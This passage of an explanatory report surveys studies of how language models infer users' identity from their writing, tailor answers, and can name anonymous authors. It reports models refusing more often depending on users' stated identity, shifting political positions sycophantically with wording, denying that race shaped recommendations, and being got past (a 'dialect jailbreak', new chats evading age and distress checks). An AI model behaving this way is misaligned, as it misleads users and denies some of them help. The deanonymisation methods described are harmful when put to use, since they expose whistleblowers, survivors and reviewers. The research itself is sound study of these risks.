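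Li, Chen and Saphra also used invented biographies in a 2024 study of refusals, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the biography described the user as younger, female or Asian American. The American football team a user supported also affected how often it refused. The biographies stated the demographic traits, so the model didn't have to infer them from the user's writing.

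*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared how models respond to a user's stated identity and to a user's dialect. The researchers gave two open models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in AAVE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or Standard English.

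Gemma 3 12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when users claimed to be Black than when they claimed to be White, while Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. Haq and Saldías also report that dialect greatly reduced refusals, and call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning a way around the model's safety training.

A simpler explanation is that most of the supposed benefit of dialect came from leaving out the biography, which may have confused the model about what it was supposed to complete. About 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, rather than safety refusals. Out of roughly 2,200 prompts in each condition, Gemma evaded 630 from the self-described Black user, 116 with the instruction in AAVE, and 95 with the instruction in Standard English and no biography. AAVE therefore did slightly worse than Standard English. Singlish did reduce evasions, to 16, but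 the study used only one Singlish instruction, so its exact wording could be responsible.

### Less fluent and less formal prose

Millions of people write to chatbots in their second language, and they seem to get slightly worse answers when their English is weaker. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started with real requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots, mostly for help with writing. They had a model translate each request into English at skill levels from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), set separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). They then collected answers from 34 open models to 5,000 of these translations.

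A one-point improvement in one of these features raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. A separate model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human raters.

The models rarely copied the user's spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor may therefore get a correctly spelled but badly organised letter.

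Content and mechanics had the largest effects on answer quality. "Content" includes how fully the writer develops the request, so some of the poorer answers may reflect poorer instructions. Human raters gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some meaning may have been lost. Among requests with closely matched meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers, so grammar is unlikely to be the main cause. This evidence suggests that the odd grammar in the message about curlews should do little harm, because the request is clear.

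In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested how writing style affects models' performance on tasks with known answers: questions about a passage, common-sense reasoning and programming. They had a model rewrite each task as 1,200 imaginary people might phrase it. Each person had an interest or job and one further trait, such as age, native language or education. A model then checked that each version still contained the information needed for the right answer. They compared these versions with rewrites in plain Standard American English, to separate the effect of style from the effect of rewriting.

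The researchers compared the quarter of personas with the highest scores to the quarter with the lowest. For Qwen3 32B, accuracy on common-sense questions was 78% for the top quarter and 73% for the bottom, and on programming it was 18% and 12%. Picking the best and worst personas after the test exaggerates the gap, because some will score badly by chance. But on the questions about a passage, personas that did badly with one of the ten models also tended to do badly with the others (a correlation of 0.84), which chance can't explain. On common-sense questions, the correlation was almost zero (0.07).

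Fourteen personas ranked in the lowest quarter on all three tasks for at least six models. Nine of them had less than a high school education, and four were elderly. The versions written for these personas used simpler sentences and expressed uncertainty more often, while those for the best-ranked personas read more like academic writing. A model wrote these versions, so the test measures how models respond to an imitation of people without a high school education, not to text such people actually wrote.

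### Inferred identity or unfamiliar prose?

A model could do worse on these rewritten tasks for two reasons. It might infer that the writer has little education and give a simpler or less careful answer. Or it might handle the prose badly because its training contained less similar text. It would then make the same mistakes even if a professor had written the message. Truong and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their results fit both.

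Other studies show that models can respond to a user's identity without cues from writing style, and to writing style without identifying the user's race. The biographies in the refusal tests stated the user's traits outright, so the models' behaviour changed without their having to infer those traits from dialect or clumsy grammar. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, each model had to guess the race of the person behind each prompt. The small open model OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet its advice changed more with dialect than that of the other two models, by 4% to 8% depending on the field. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for only 9.7% of the AAVE prompts.

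The OLMo result isn't conclusive, because a model's guess when asked may differ from what it represents while giving advice. Guesses about race may still matter in some cases. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by about $1,240 depending on whether it guessed the user was Black or White, after controlling for the prompt's intended race and reading level. But most of those guesses probably came from names and stated race rather than writing style.

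A better test would vary the prose and the stated identity independently. Researchers could send the second salary question with a note that the writer is a native speaker typing in a hurry, and the first with a note that the writer is still learning English. If the model gave the lower figure to the stated learner, it would be responding to identity; if it still gave the lower figure to the clumsily worded question, it would be responding to the prose. Haq and Saldías came close to this design but never combined a dialect with a stated identity in one prompt.

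Each cause needs a different remedy. If a model gives worse answers to people it takes to be uneducated, developers can train it to ignore that guess when it is irrelevant, or keep biographical details, such as having left school at 15, out of its context. Neither change would help if the model misreads a request written in Pidgin. In that case, developers can add more Pidgin to the training data, or have the model restate the request in standard English and ask the user to confirm it before answering.

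The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to disregard the user's characteristics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested this, and it worked for political questions but not for questions about medicine, law, benefits or salaries. One would expect this if most of the differences in those fields come from the conversation's topic and wording, which the instruction doesn't change.

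## When does tailoring an answer to an inferred user help or mislead?

Giving everyone the same answer would serve many people badly, even though it would avoid unequal treatment. The student who asked about random slopes wants a short explanation and may be reading it in a second language. A statistician would find the same explanation too basic, and a twelve-year-old couldn't follow it. A good teacher would adjust to all three, usually without asking. Researchers call it implicit personalisation when a model changes its answer to suit traits that it has inferred and the user hasn't stated.

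### Form and substance

A model can adapt the form of an answer, such as its reading level, length, language or units. It can also adapt the substance, meaning the facts, the recommendations, and any moral or political judgements. One simple rule would let inferences about the user affect form but never substance.

The best argument for this rule is that some wrong guesses are harder for the user to notice than others. If a chatbot wrongly assumes the student is a beginner in English, the student sees very short sentences and can ask for more detail. But if it wrongly assumes the student is poor and says there are no direct flights, as Llama did when Chen and colleagues altered its activations, the answer looks normal and the student has no reason to question it.

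But changing the form of an answer can also change its substance. A pint of stock is 568 ml in Britain and 473 ml in the United States, so if the model guesses a cook's nationality wrongly, the cook may use 20% too much without noticing. Simplifying an answer can also remove something the user needs. If the student's supervisor wants slopes that vary between seasons, a beginner's explanation might not mention that three seasons are too few to estimate that variation well, although an examiner could well ask about it. Whether the user would notice a wrong guess and could easily correct it is therefore a better test than whether the tailoring changes form or substance.

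*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalised models sometimes answer factual questions to fit the user's history rather than the truth. The paper attributes this to an overlap between how models represent facts and how they represent the user. Its proposed fix, which adjusts the model as it answers, substantially improved accuracy while keeping the personalisation.

### Doses, laws and distress

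The rule that a chatbot shouldn't change the facts it gives based on a guess about the user is hardest to apply when the right answer depends on who is asking. For example, a safe dose of a painkiller depends on age, and doctors advise against aspirin for most children, so a chatbot that ignored age could give dangerous advice. But guessing the writer's age is a poor solution, because models often get it wrong and a parent may be asking about a child. A medicine leaflet avoids the problem by listing the dose for each age group, and a chatbot can do the same.

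Law raises the same difficulty. The student's spelling suggests Britain, but a British student who rents a flat in Berlin needs to know German tenancy law. The applicable law depends on where the flat is, and prose style is weak evidence of that. The chatbot can ask where the flat is, or it can say which country's law it is describing so that the student will notice if it is the wrong one.

In both cases the facts are the same for everyone, but the user's situation determines which of them apply. The model therefore needs information about that situation, which may have little to do with the kind of person the writing suggests.

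Distress is different because waiting for the user to state it may be dangerous. If someone writes hopelessly about their life and then asks how much of a drug is fatal, the model should change the content of its answer as well as the tone. A false alarm may annoy a pharmacology student, but missing real distress could lead to a death. The model is therefore justified in acting on much weaker evidence of distress than it would need for a guess about someone's income.

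This reasoning doesn't extend to every request from an unhappy person. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "unsolicited care provision", in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then adds unrelated personal guidance, such as mental health resources. In one case, a user asked for the definition of a financial term, and the model brought up the user's inheritance, stress and loss of a grandparent.

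Models can also miss signs of danger when they lose the context. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat with Claude could still get detailed information about harmful substances by opening a new chat.

### Political views inferred from wording

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It includes open agreement, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also lists leaving out uncomfortable caveats, matching the user's level of certainty, and deferring to the user when the model should engage critically. An answer can do any of these without stating anything false.

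Most studies of political sycophancy tell the model what the user believes. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, instead changed the wording of questions. They gave ten models pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as *undocumented migrants* and *illegal immigrants*. The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia.

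Every model's answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Among the seven open models, changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The rate was 24.0% when models chose from fixed options and 9.8% when they answered in their own words, though the latter ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers. The three closed models reversed sides in 4.2% of pairs. Nearly all of those reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in fewer than 1%.

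As with dialect, the models may have reacted to the wording without inferring anything about the user. In their training data, texts that say *illegal immigrants* probably argue for stricter policy more often than texts that say *undocumented migrants*, and a model could just be reproducing that pattern.

A changed answer also isn't always sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to provoke sycophancy may contain real evidence, in which case a model is right to change its answer. In a second test by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the question included a claim, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services. The shifts were larger in this test (1.14 points), but some of them may be reasonable responses to the claim. Swapping one label for another gives a model much less reason to change its answer.

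### The assumed questioner

A model may also make assumptions about a user who has given no political clue. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the kind of questionnaire researchers use to measure political bias. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14% and 43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers shifted toward those of Democrats, but by much less.

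The researchers suspected that the models already assumed a left-leaning questioner. When asked which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear", with no identity given, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely questioner were of a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

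This is suggestive, but a model that leans left for other reasons might also expect people to want left-leaning answers. The results of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also don't fit the explanation well. If models already assumed a liberal user, liberal wording should change little. But liberal users pulled the models towards one side, and wording and claims from that side moved answers by 0.74 points from a neutral baseline, compared with only 0.23 for the other side. The baseline used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

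### Views inferred from real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to everyday use. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions. The researchers then had two models explain policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's chat history, and the student rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views.

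Access to the history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had worked out the student's politics. When students rated the model's description of their views as very accurate, its explanations matched those views more closely, by a quarter to half a point, than when it had declined to guess. Some students may have stated their opinions in the chats, and the estimates are imprecise because there were only 38 people. Still, the result suggests that accurate profiling can also cause problems, because better inference can produce more slanted explanations.

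The same study tested personal advice, using ten situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of its answers. That share rose by 45 percentage points when the model was given a summary of the user's past chats and told to personalise. The rise was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Part of the effect did not depend on information about the user, since adding unrelated conversations from no particular person raised the figure by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

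A developer who tests for sycophancy only with stated opinions could miss a model that adapts to the opinions it assumes a user holds. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models either a user's opinion or a description of the user's political type. How far a model moved towards the stated opinion didn't reliably predict how far it moved towards the views it associated with the type.

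### Recommendations that follow apparent ethnicity

A recommendation can be tailored to someone's identity without containing any error that the person could spot. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some users stated their race. Others only hinted at it, by mentioning something associated with a group, such as volunteering for a charity that mainly serves Black communities, or by writing in a dialect. For each list of recommendations, the researchers calculated:

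average share = (sum of the group's share of the population in each recommended place) / (number of places)

Stating a race had the largest effect, except for White users. Associations had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had almost none. The models therefore responded mainly to content, and the study gives little evidence that writing style alone changes where a chatbot tells people to live. Dialect alone did sometimes change which transport options the models stressed: subway and bus links for Black users, bike lanes for Hispanic users, and access by car for Asian users.

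The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. These are the average percentages of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users:

| Model | No clue to race | Clue given, model denied using it | Clue given, model admitted using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1 | 15.1 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
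| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The models' answers usually acknowledged the largest effects, which occurred mostly when users had stated their race. The smaller shifts in the middle column are harder to detect because a user who asks about them gets a denial and has no second list to compare.

Some Black users may want to live in a neighbourhood with more Black residents, and a model that ignored this wish when they stated it would be unhelpful. Ignoring race isn't neutral, because the neighbourhood lists for users who gave no clue to their race closely resembled those for White users. But tailoring can narrow people's options severely. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents.

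All seven models date from 2024, and newer results suggest that demographic details matter less for political answers. In the 2026 tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, biographies giving the user's race, gender, age and education changed the models' political answers very little, while a stated ideology changed them a lot. Even if a model doesn't use the user's race when discussing gun control, it may still do so when recommending a neighbourhood, where residents' race is a matter of public record.

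### What tailoring costs in privacy

Hiding a user's writing style from a model keeps the model from using it to identify them, but also from adapting to it. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) measured how this protection affects personalization. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 past tweets from 250 people and had it rephrase a new tweet in each person's voice. They then had the model rewrite the past tweets in neutral, formal prose, without slang, cultural references or personal details, and repeated the task with these versions.

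Two other models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each result with a version written by a human and chose the more personal one. They preferred Claude's version 49.7% of the time when it was based on the original tweets, but only 13.0% of the time when it was based on the neutralised tweets. GPT-4.1's preference for Claude fell from 56.8% to 3.6%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 42.6% to 22.4%. The judges found that the neutralised tweets had kept their meaning in 94.8% of cases.

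The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from style, because the rewriting also removed content. Arefin and Hammad didn't test whether anyone could still identify the writers, and 48.4% of the neutralised profiles still contained details of the person's life.

Ghostwriting depends most on knowing a user's style, because it has to imitate their voice. Explaining random slopes requires far less, perhaps only knowing that the reader prefers plain English. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, but a preference shared by a quarter of users supplies only two bits. A service could store that preference as a setting and discard the user's writing, which would keep most of the benefit for explanations with little loss of privacy. The conflict between tailoring and privacy is much harder to avoid in ghostwriting.

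### Asking or guessing

A chatbot can also ask. Whether it should depends on how likely its guess is to be right (p), the cost of a wrong answer (L) and the cost of asking (c). Asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a question takes the user ten seconds to answer. If an explanation at the wrong level takes 20 seconds to correct, the model should ask only when its guess is less than 50% likely to be right. If advice based on the wrong country's law wastes two hours, the model should ask unless its guess is at least 99.9% likely to be right. Llama identified the right country for 81% of the ChatGPT users, which is accurate enough for choosing between *colour* and *color* but not for giving advice on a tenancy.

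Asking users for everything in advance takes a lot of their time. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a summary of a survey about the user's life and personality, another's had notes from earlier chats, and a third's had neither. The survey took a median of 26 minutes, for which participants were paid. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The trial measured how people felt and behaved, not whether the advice was better, but the result gives little reason to make users fill in a long form.

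A short question when it matters is much less of a burden, and users can decline to answer it, whereas they can't object to an inference they don't know the model has made. The question should be about what the chatbot needs to know to answer well, rather than who the user is. "Would you like the short version?" is useful to the student, but "Is English your first language?" may offend them, and the answer would reveal more than the chatbot needs.

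Users can give false answers, though, and teenagers have an obvious reason to lie about their age. Common Sense Media found that Claude's age checks were inconsistent and that users could bypass them by starting a new chat. Models can also lose track of a true answer. In the tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the small models still rated the user's stated age group as most probable about 90% of the time after six rounds of neutral conversation, but Gemma did so for stated gender only 69% of the time.

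### What OpenAI's guidelines allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published guidelines for its models' behaviour, tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Context or the user's history can override the rules it classes as "guidelines", but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

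This ranking comes close to separating form from substance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists taking an objective point of view, not lying and not being sycophantic among the user-level rules in the February 2025 version. If those ranks still apply, a model is allowed to infer from a user's prose that they would like a more casual tone, but not that they would like a more conservative account of immigration.

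The October 2025 version adds that, in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level. It separately lets OpenAI set rules that vary with user characteristics such as age. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. The results for GPT-6 Luna, released a year later, show one such gap. A user could often reverse the model's political position by changing only a question's vocabulary, without asking it to take a side.

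## What harm can a right or a wrong identification do?

When a chatbot pitches an answer at the wrong level, the user can ask again. A person whom a model names as the author of an anonymous text may lose a job or have to move, and may never learn how it happened. Models working from memory are mostly a threat to people who have published a lot. Many people with the most to lose have published little, but they often face an opponent who already knows them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* calls anonymity relational, because one person may know enough to identify a speaker when another doesn't.

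### Whistleblowers and employees

An employer who gets hold of an anonymous complaint also has years of staff emails and a fair idea of who knew the facts in it. Given one email, the tournament system described earlier could usually find another by the same Enron employee, but none of the tests described so far matched complaints to staff emails. Complaints are more formal than emails, and stylometry usually becomes less accurate when the genre changes.

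Suppose ten employees are equally likely to have written a complaint. If a method had the same error rates that LambdaG has on chat logs, a match with one employee's writing would raise the probability that they wrote it from 10% to about 70%. With the error rates LambdaG has on academic papers, the probability would rise to about 31%. Neither is close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, but an employer can pass someone over for promotion because of a suspicion.

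The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers requires organisations that receive a report to protect the writer's identity and any information from which someone could deduce it. The report's wording may now be such information, so an investigator who needs to share the allegations would do better to pass on a summary than the original.

Employers may also try to identify employees who review them on sites such as Glassdoor. In April 2026 Piper predicted that within a year or two a company would be able to paste a detailed review into an AI and learn who wrote it. This already looks plausible for a programmer who posts on public forums every day. For someone with no public writing, the company would have to rely on its own emails or on the facts in the review. If the review mentions the writer's job, office and leaving date, the company may be able to identify them without a model.

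### Peer reviewers

An author with a rejected paper has a complete copy of the review and a motive to identify the reviewer. The strongest evidence that identification works today comes from peer review, where Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for over half of the ICML reviews. Those reviews were six years old, so an author who can't identify a reviewer this year can keep the review and try again with a better model.

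Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, writes that the reviewers who already choose to give up their anonymity are mostly senior people in secure jobs, and expects few others to join them. Senior reviewers may also be the easiest to recognise. Six researchers contributed their own reviews to the study by Desai and colleagues, and Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior, compared with 23% of those by the other four. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, though, and among ICML reviewers, the number of papers and citations hardly predicted which reviewers were recognised.

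Weinberg quotes a later article by Piper, who concludes that anonymous peer review "does not look like it will hold up any longer", partly because few people could have reviewed any given paper. One of Weinberg's readers is less worried, arguing that blind review in philosophy already depends on honour because reviewers could nearly always find out who wrote a paper from conference talks and posted drafts. This is a good argument about the anonymity of authors, but it works less well for reviewers, who don't post drafts of their reviews.

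### Abuse survivors and dissidents

A survivor who posts in a support forum may have more to fear from a former partner than from a stranger. The former partner has years of the survivor's text messages and knows what happened, so they might recognise the story even without comparing the writing style. A model could search thousands of posts for one that matches, which few people would do by hand. It would probably also find posts by other people with similar stories.

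Strangers also try to identify survivors. Greene (2026), in *Nine Years After #MeToo, One Answer for Survivors Is ‘So What?’*, describes efforts to expose the anonymous plaintiff in a sexual-assault lawsuit against Cornell University. These efforts do not show that writing style would reveal a plaintiff's name. Lawyers and judges write most of the text in a lawsuit, so it contains little of the plaintiff's own prose. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* cites a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles.

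A government looking for a dissident can combine posts with phone records, informants and seized computers. The experiment that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts suggests that a model could help link a careless pseudonymous account to a named person. But the people in it wrote mostly in English and weren't hiding, so it is a poor guide to how well a model would identify someone who writes in Persian and keeps personal details out of their posts. Still, a police state may not need high precision. If it is willing to question 20 people to find one, a shortlist of 20 is good enough, and the other 19 suffer as well.

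### Ordinary chatbot users

A chatbot company usually has the user's email address, so it doesn't need to work out their name from their writing. The risk is greater when conversations leave the company without the account details, for example through a leak or a published data set. If the user has published nothing, their style almost certainly wouldn't identify them. The facts they mention still might, as they apparently did for at least nine of the 125 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had released.

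A profile can also do harm. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* warns that companies could connect forum posts to customer records for targeted advertising, and that criminals could tailor scams to each victim. In an experiment it cites, AI agents used public information to compile comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. The agents then wrote phishing emails, and people clicked the links in them about as often as they clicked links in emails written by human experts.

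### Naming the wrong person

Claude attributed writing by Piper's friends to other people in the same circle, and Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from those around them. Such a mistake can do more damage than a random one. If an anonymous message accuses someone in the group, people may well believe that a mutual friend wrote it, but not that a distant stranger did.

When a model working from memory misidentifies an unknown writer, it usually names someone better known. People who publish a lot therefore risk having other people's writing attributed to them, as well as having their own anonymous writing recognised.

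Even a small error rate produces many wrong names when someone runs a tool on thousands of texts. In 10,000 texts like those that Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 would name the wrong person with at least 80% confidence for about 30, Gemini 4 Argon for about 330, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for about 510. A larger share of the names would be wrong if the model knew few of the writers, as the earlier base-rate calculation implies.

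It is hard to prove that you didn't write something. Running the model again may not help, because it can give the same wrong name every time. *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the web-search experiments, and one reader commented that a model's answer could never prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt but might someday persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. The police might then search an innocent suspect's phone before the suspect could clear their name.

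### Imitation

A model that recognises a writer can sometimes write like them too. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and the name of a forum, with no samples of the user's writing, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. These are the results for 565 accounts, grouped by whether the model rated the account as familiar and whether it had identified the user from real comments:

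| Accounts | Number | At least one imitation recognised as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and identified | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Unfamiliar but identified | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Unfamiliar and not identified | 149 | 0 |

The 45% is for the accounts most familiar to the model, and the figure across all accounts is 16%. The same model also wrote and judged the comments, so it could succeed by repeating its own mistake. If it wrongly associates a user with semicolons, it will put them in the imitation and then treat them as a sign of that user. The test therefore doesn't show that the imitations would fool another model or the user's friends.

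Imitation makes identification more dangerous. Someone could post a threat in another person's style from a new account, and anyone who asked a model who wrote it might get the victim's name. People who did write something damaging can also claim that a machine imitated them.

### The case for identification

Identification can also help victims. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife and wrote messages in her name to hide it, copying her use of semicolons. Forensic linguists compared those messages with both spouses' earlier writing.

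Another of Schneier's readers suggested that the new methods could distinguish bots from humans and identify a teenager who abuses others online. The best models can already spot AI-written posts without identifying anyone, and they rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Stopping a bully may require a name, but the police can often get account records from the platform, and these are much better evidence than writing style. Style would be most useful when the records don't identify anyone, for instance to suggest that one person runs several throwaway accounts.

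*Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) proposes a way to make influential accounts more accountable without guessing who runs them. Personal diaries and hobby groups would keep full pseudonymity. Platforms would check the government identity documents of smaller influencers and local news pages but wouldn't publish their names. Celebrities and national media would face independent fact-checking. This would avoid false matches based on style, but it would create identity records that hackers could steal.

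Piper thinks the benefits of anonymity outweigh the abuse that comes with it. Piper argues that society can easily make it impossible to express reasonable opinions or live a decent life, and that anonymity is then the only protection. Gay people, for example, could hardly have written openly about their lives for most of American history.

Some of the harm also predates language models. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, models don't necessarily exceed what a skilled investigator can do, since they use the same clues, but they make the work much cheaper. If so, little changes for a whistleblower whom a large company is already determined to find. More changes for people who were never worth an investigator's time. At $1 to $4 per attempt, a company could search for 1,000 minor critics for at most $4,000. The high cost of investigating used to protect most of them,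 and they lose that protection even if the models have no new skill.

There is also evidence that models can recognise authors from their text better than human researchers can. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested searches based on facts about people. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) instead gave human researchers and models a short list of possible authors for scientific texts, all experts in closely related fields. The humans picked the right author 11% of the time and the models 42%. If that gap holds up, models threaten blind review partly because they are more accurate than people, and not only because they cost less.

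### What users expect

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information), tested whether people can predict what a model will infer about a writer. They recruited 240 American adults and showed each four short comments from a set of 32 that a model had written for invented people. Each comment gave away one of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth. The participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. They then learned the answer and said how concerned they would be about including the comment in a chatbot conversation.

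On average, participants rated the right trait as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone choosing among the five possible ratings at random. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Eight percent recognised the risk in all four comments (about 3% would by answering at random), and 14% missed it in all four (about 13% at random). People who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely used them.

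Participants also expected many inferences that the comments didn't support, so they weren't simply complacent. Some of their misses were understandable, too. For example, the comment "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" supposedly revealed that the writer was single. Many married people also struggle with laundry, so a participant could reasonably think the comment revealed nothing about relationships.

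After learning the answers, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four inferences, while 28% weren't concerned about any. Concern varied little by type of trait. These figures may understate how people would feel about their own messages, since the comments were about invented strangers. But the practice question had already made it clear that the study was about privacy, which may have raised concern. Wang and colleagues asked only about traits, so the study doesn't show whether people expect a chatbot to recognise them by name.

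### Inferred traits in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information that relates to an identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns comments that former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank sent to an EU agency. The agency replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to a consultancy. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. By the same reasoning, much of what people tell a chatbot relates to them.

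Whether a writer is identifiable depends partly on who has the text. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, it matters whether the recipient of coded data can reasonably identify the person. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2025) quotes an earlier case (C-479/22 P) about a press release on alleged misconduct. The Court found that searching the web to identify the person did not take disproportionate effort. An automated search that costs a few dollars would probably not count as disproportionate effort either.

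Better models can therefore turn a file of anonymous comments into personal data even if the comments stay the same. Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* concludes that organisations must periodically review whether their protection is still good enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the recipient-based test to the GDPR.

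The GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online (C-184/20). The Court held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing sensitive data because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* reads the ruling as covering any personal data that could indirectly reveal one of the protected traits.

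A company that records a chatbot's guess that a user is gay or Muslim would probably need explicit consent or another of the GDPR's exceptions. Guesses about age or income are ordinary personal data, which the GDPR protects less strictly. In a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21), the EU Court of Justice held that the restrictions on sensitive data apply whether or not the information revealed is correct.

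It is less clear how strong an inference has to be for data to count as sensitive. A partner's name allows a simple deduction, but a model can find a faint clue to a writer's politics in almost any message. If that were enough, nearly all prose would be sensitive data. Certainty isn't required, since in 2024 the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though some customers might have been buying for someone else (C-21/23). The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it would probably not stop a former partner from searching a forum in private, though it could apply once they published the name.

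Nini and colleagues call grammar a "behavioral biometric", but it may not count as one in law. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technically processing a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Writing habits could fit that definition. However, in its 2025 guidelines on the Act's banned practices, the European Commission counts typing rhythm as biometric data when it is used to infer emotions, but not the written text. The guidelines aren't binding, but the distinction matters because the Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. If the same distinction applies to that ban, the ban doesn't cover a system that sorts people by their prose, although the GDPR still does.

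In the United States, legal protection depends on the state. The Illinois law on biometric privacy explicitly excludes writing samples. California's consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics or attitudes, even if the traits involved aren't biometric. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to know what a business has inferred about them, even if the business made the inferences itself.

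## Can writers hide their style?

Writers can hide much of their style, and language models have made this easy. Hiding their identity is harder, because a rewritten text still contains the same topics, opinions and facts. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise peer reviews, leading models could identify the reviewer in about 15% of cases, down from about 41%. Disguising research papers made much less difference.

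### Imitation, disguise and translation

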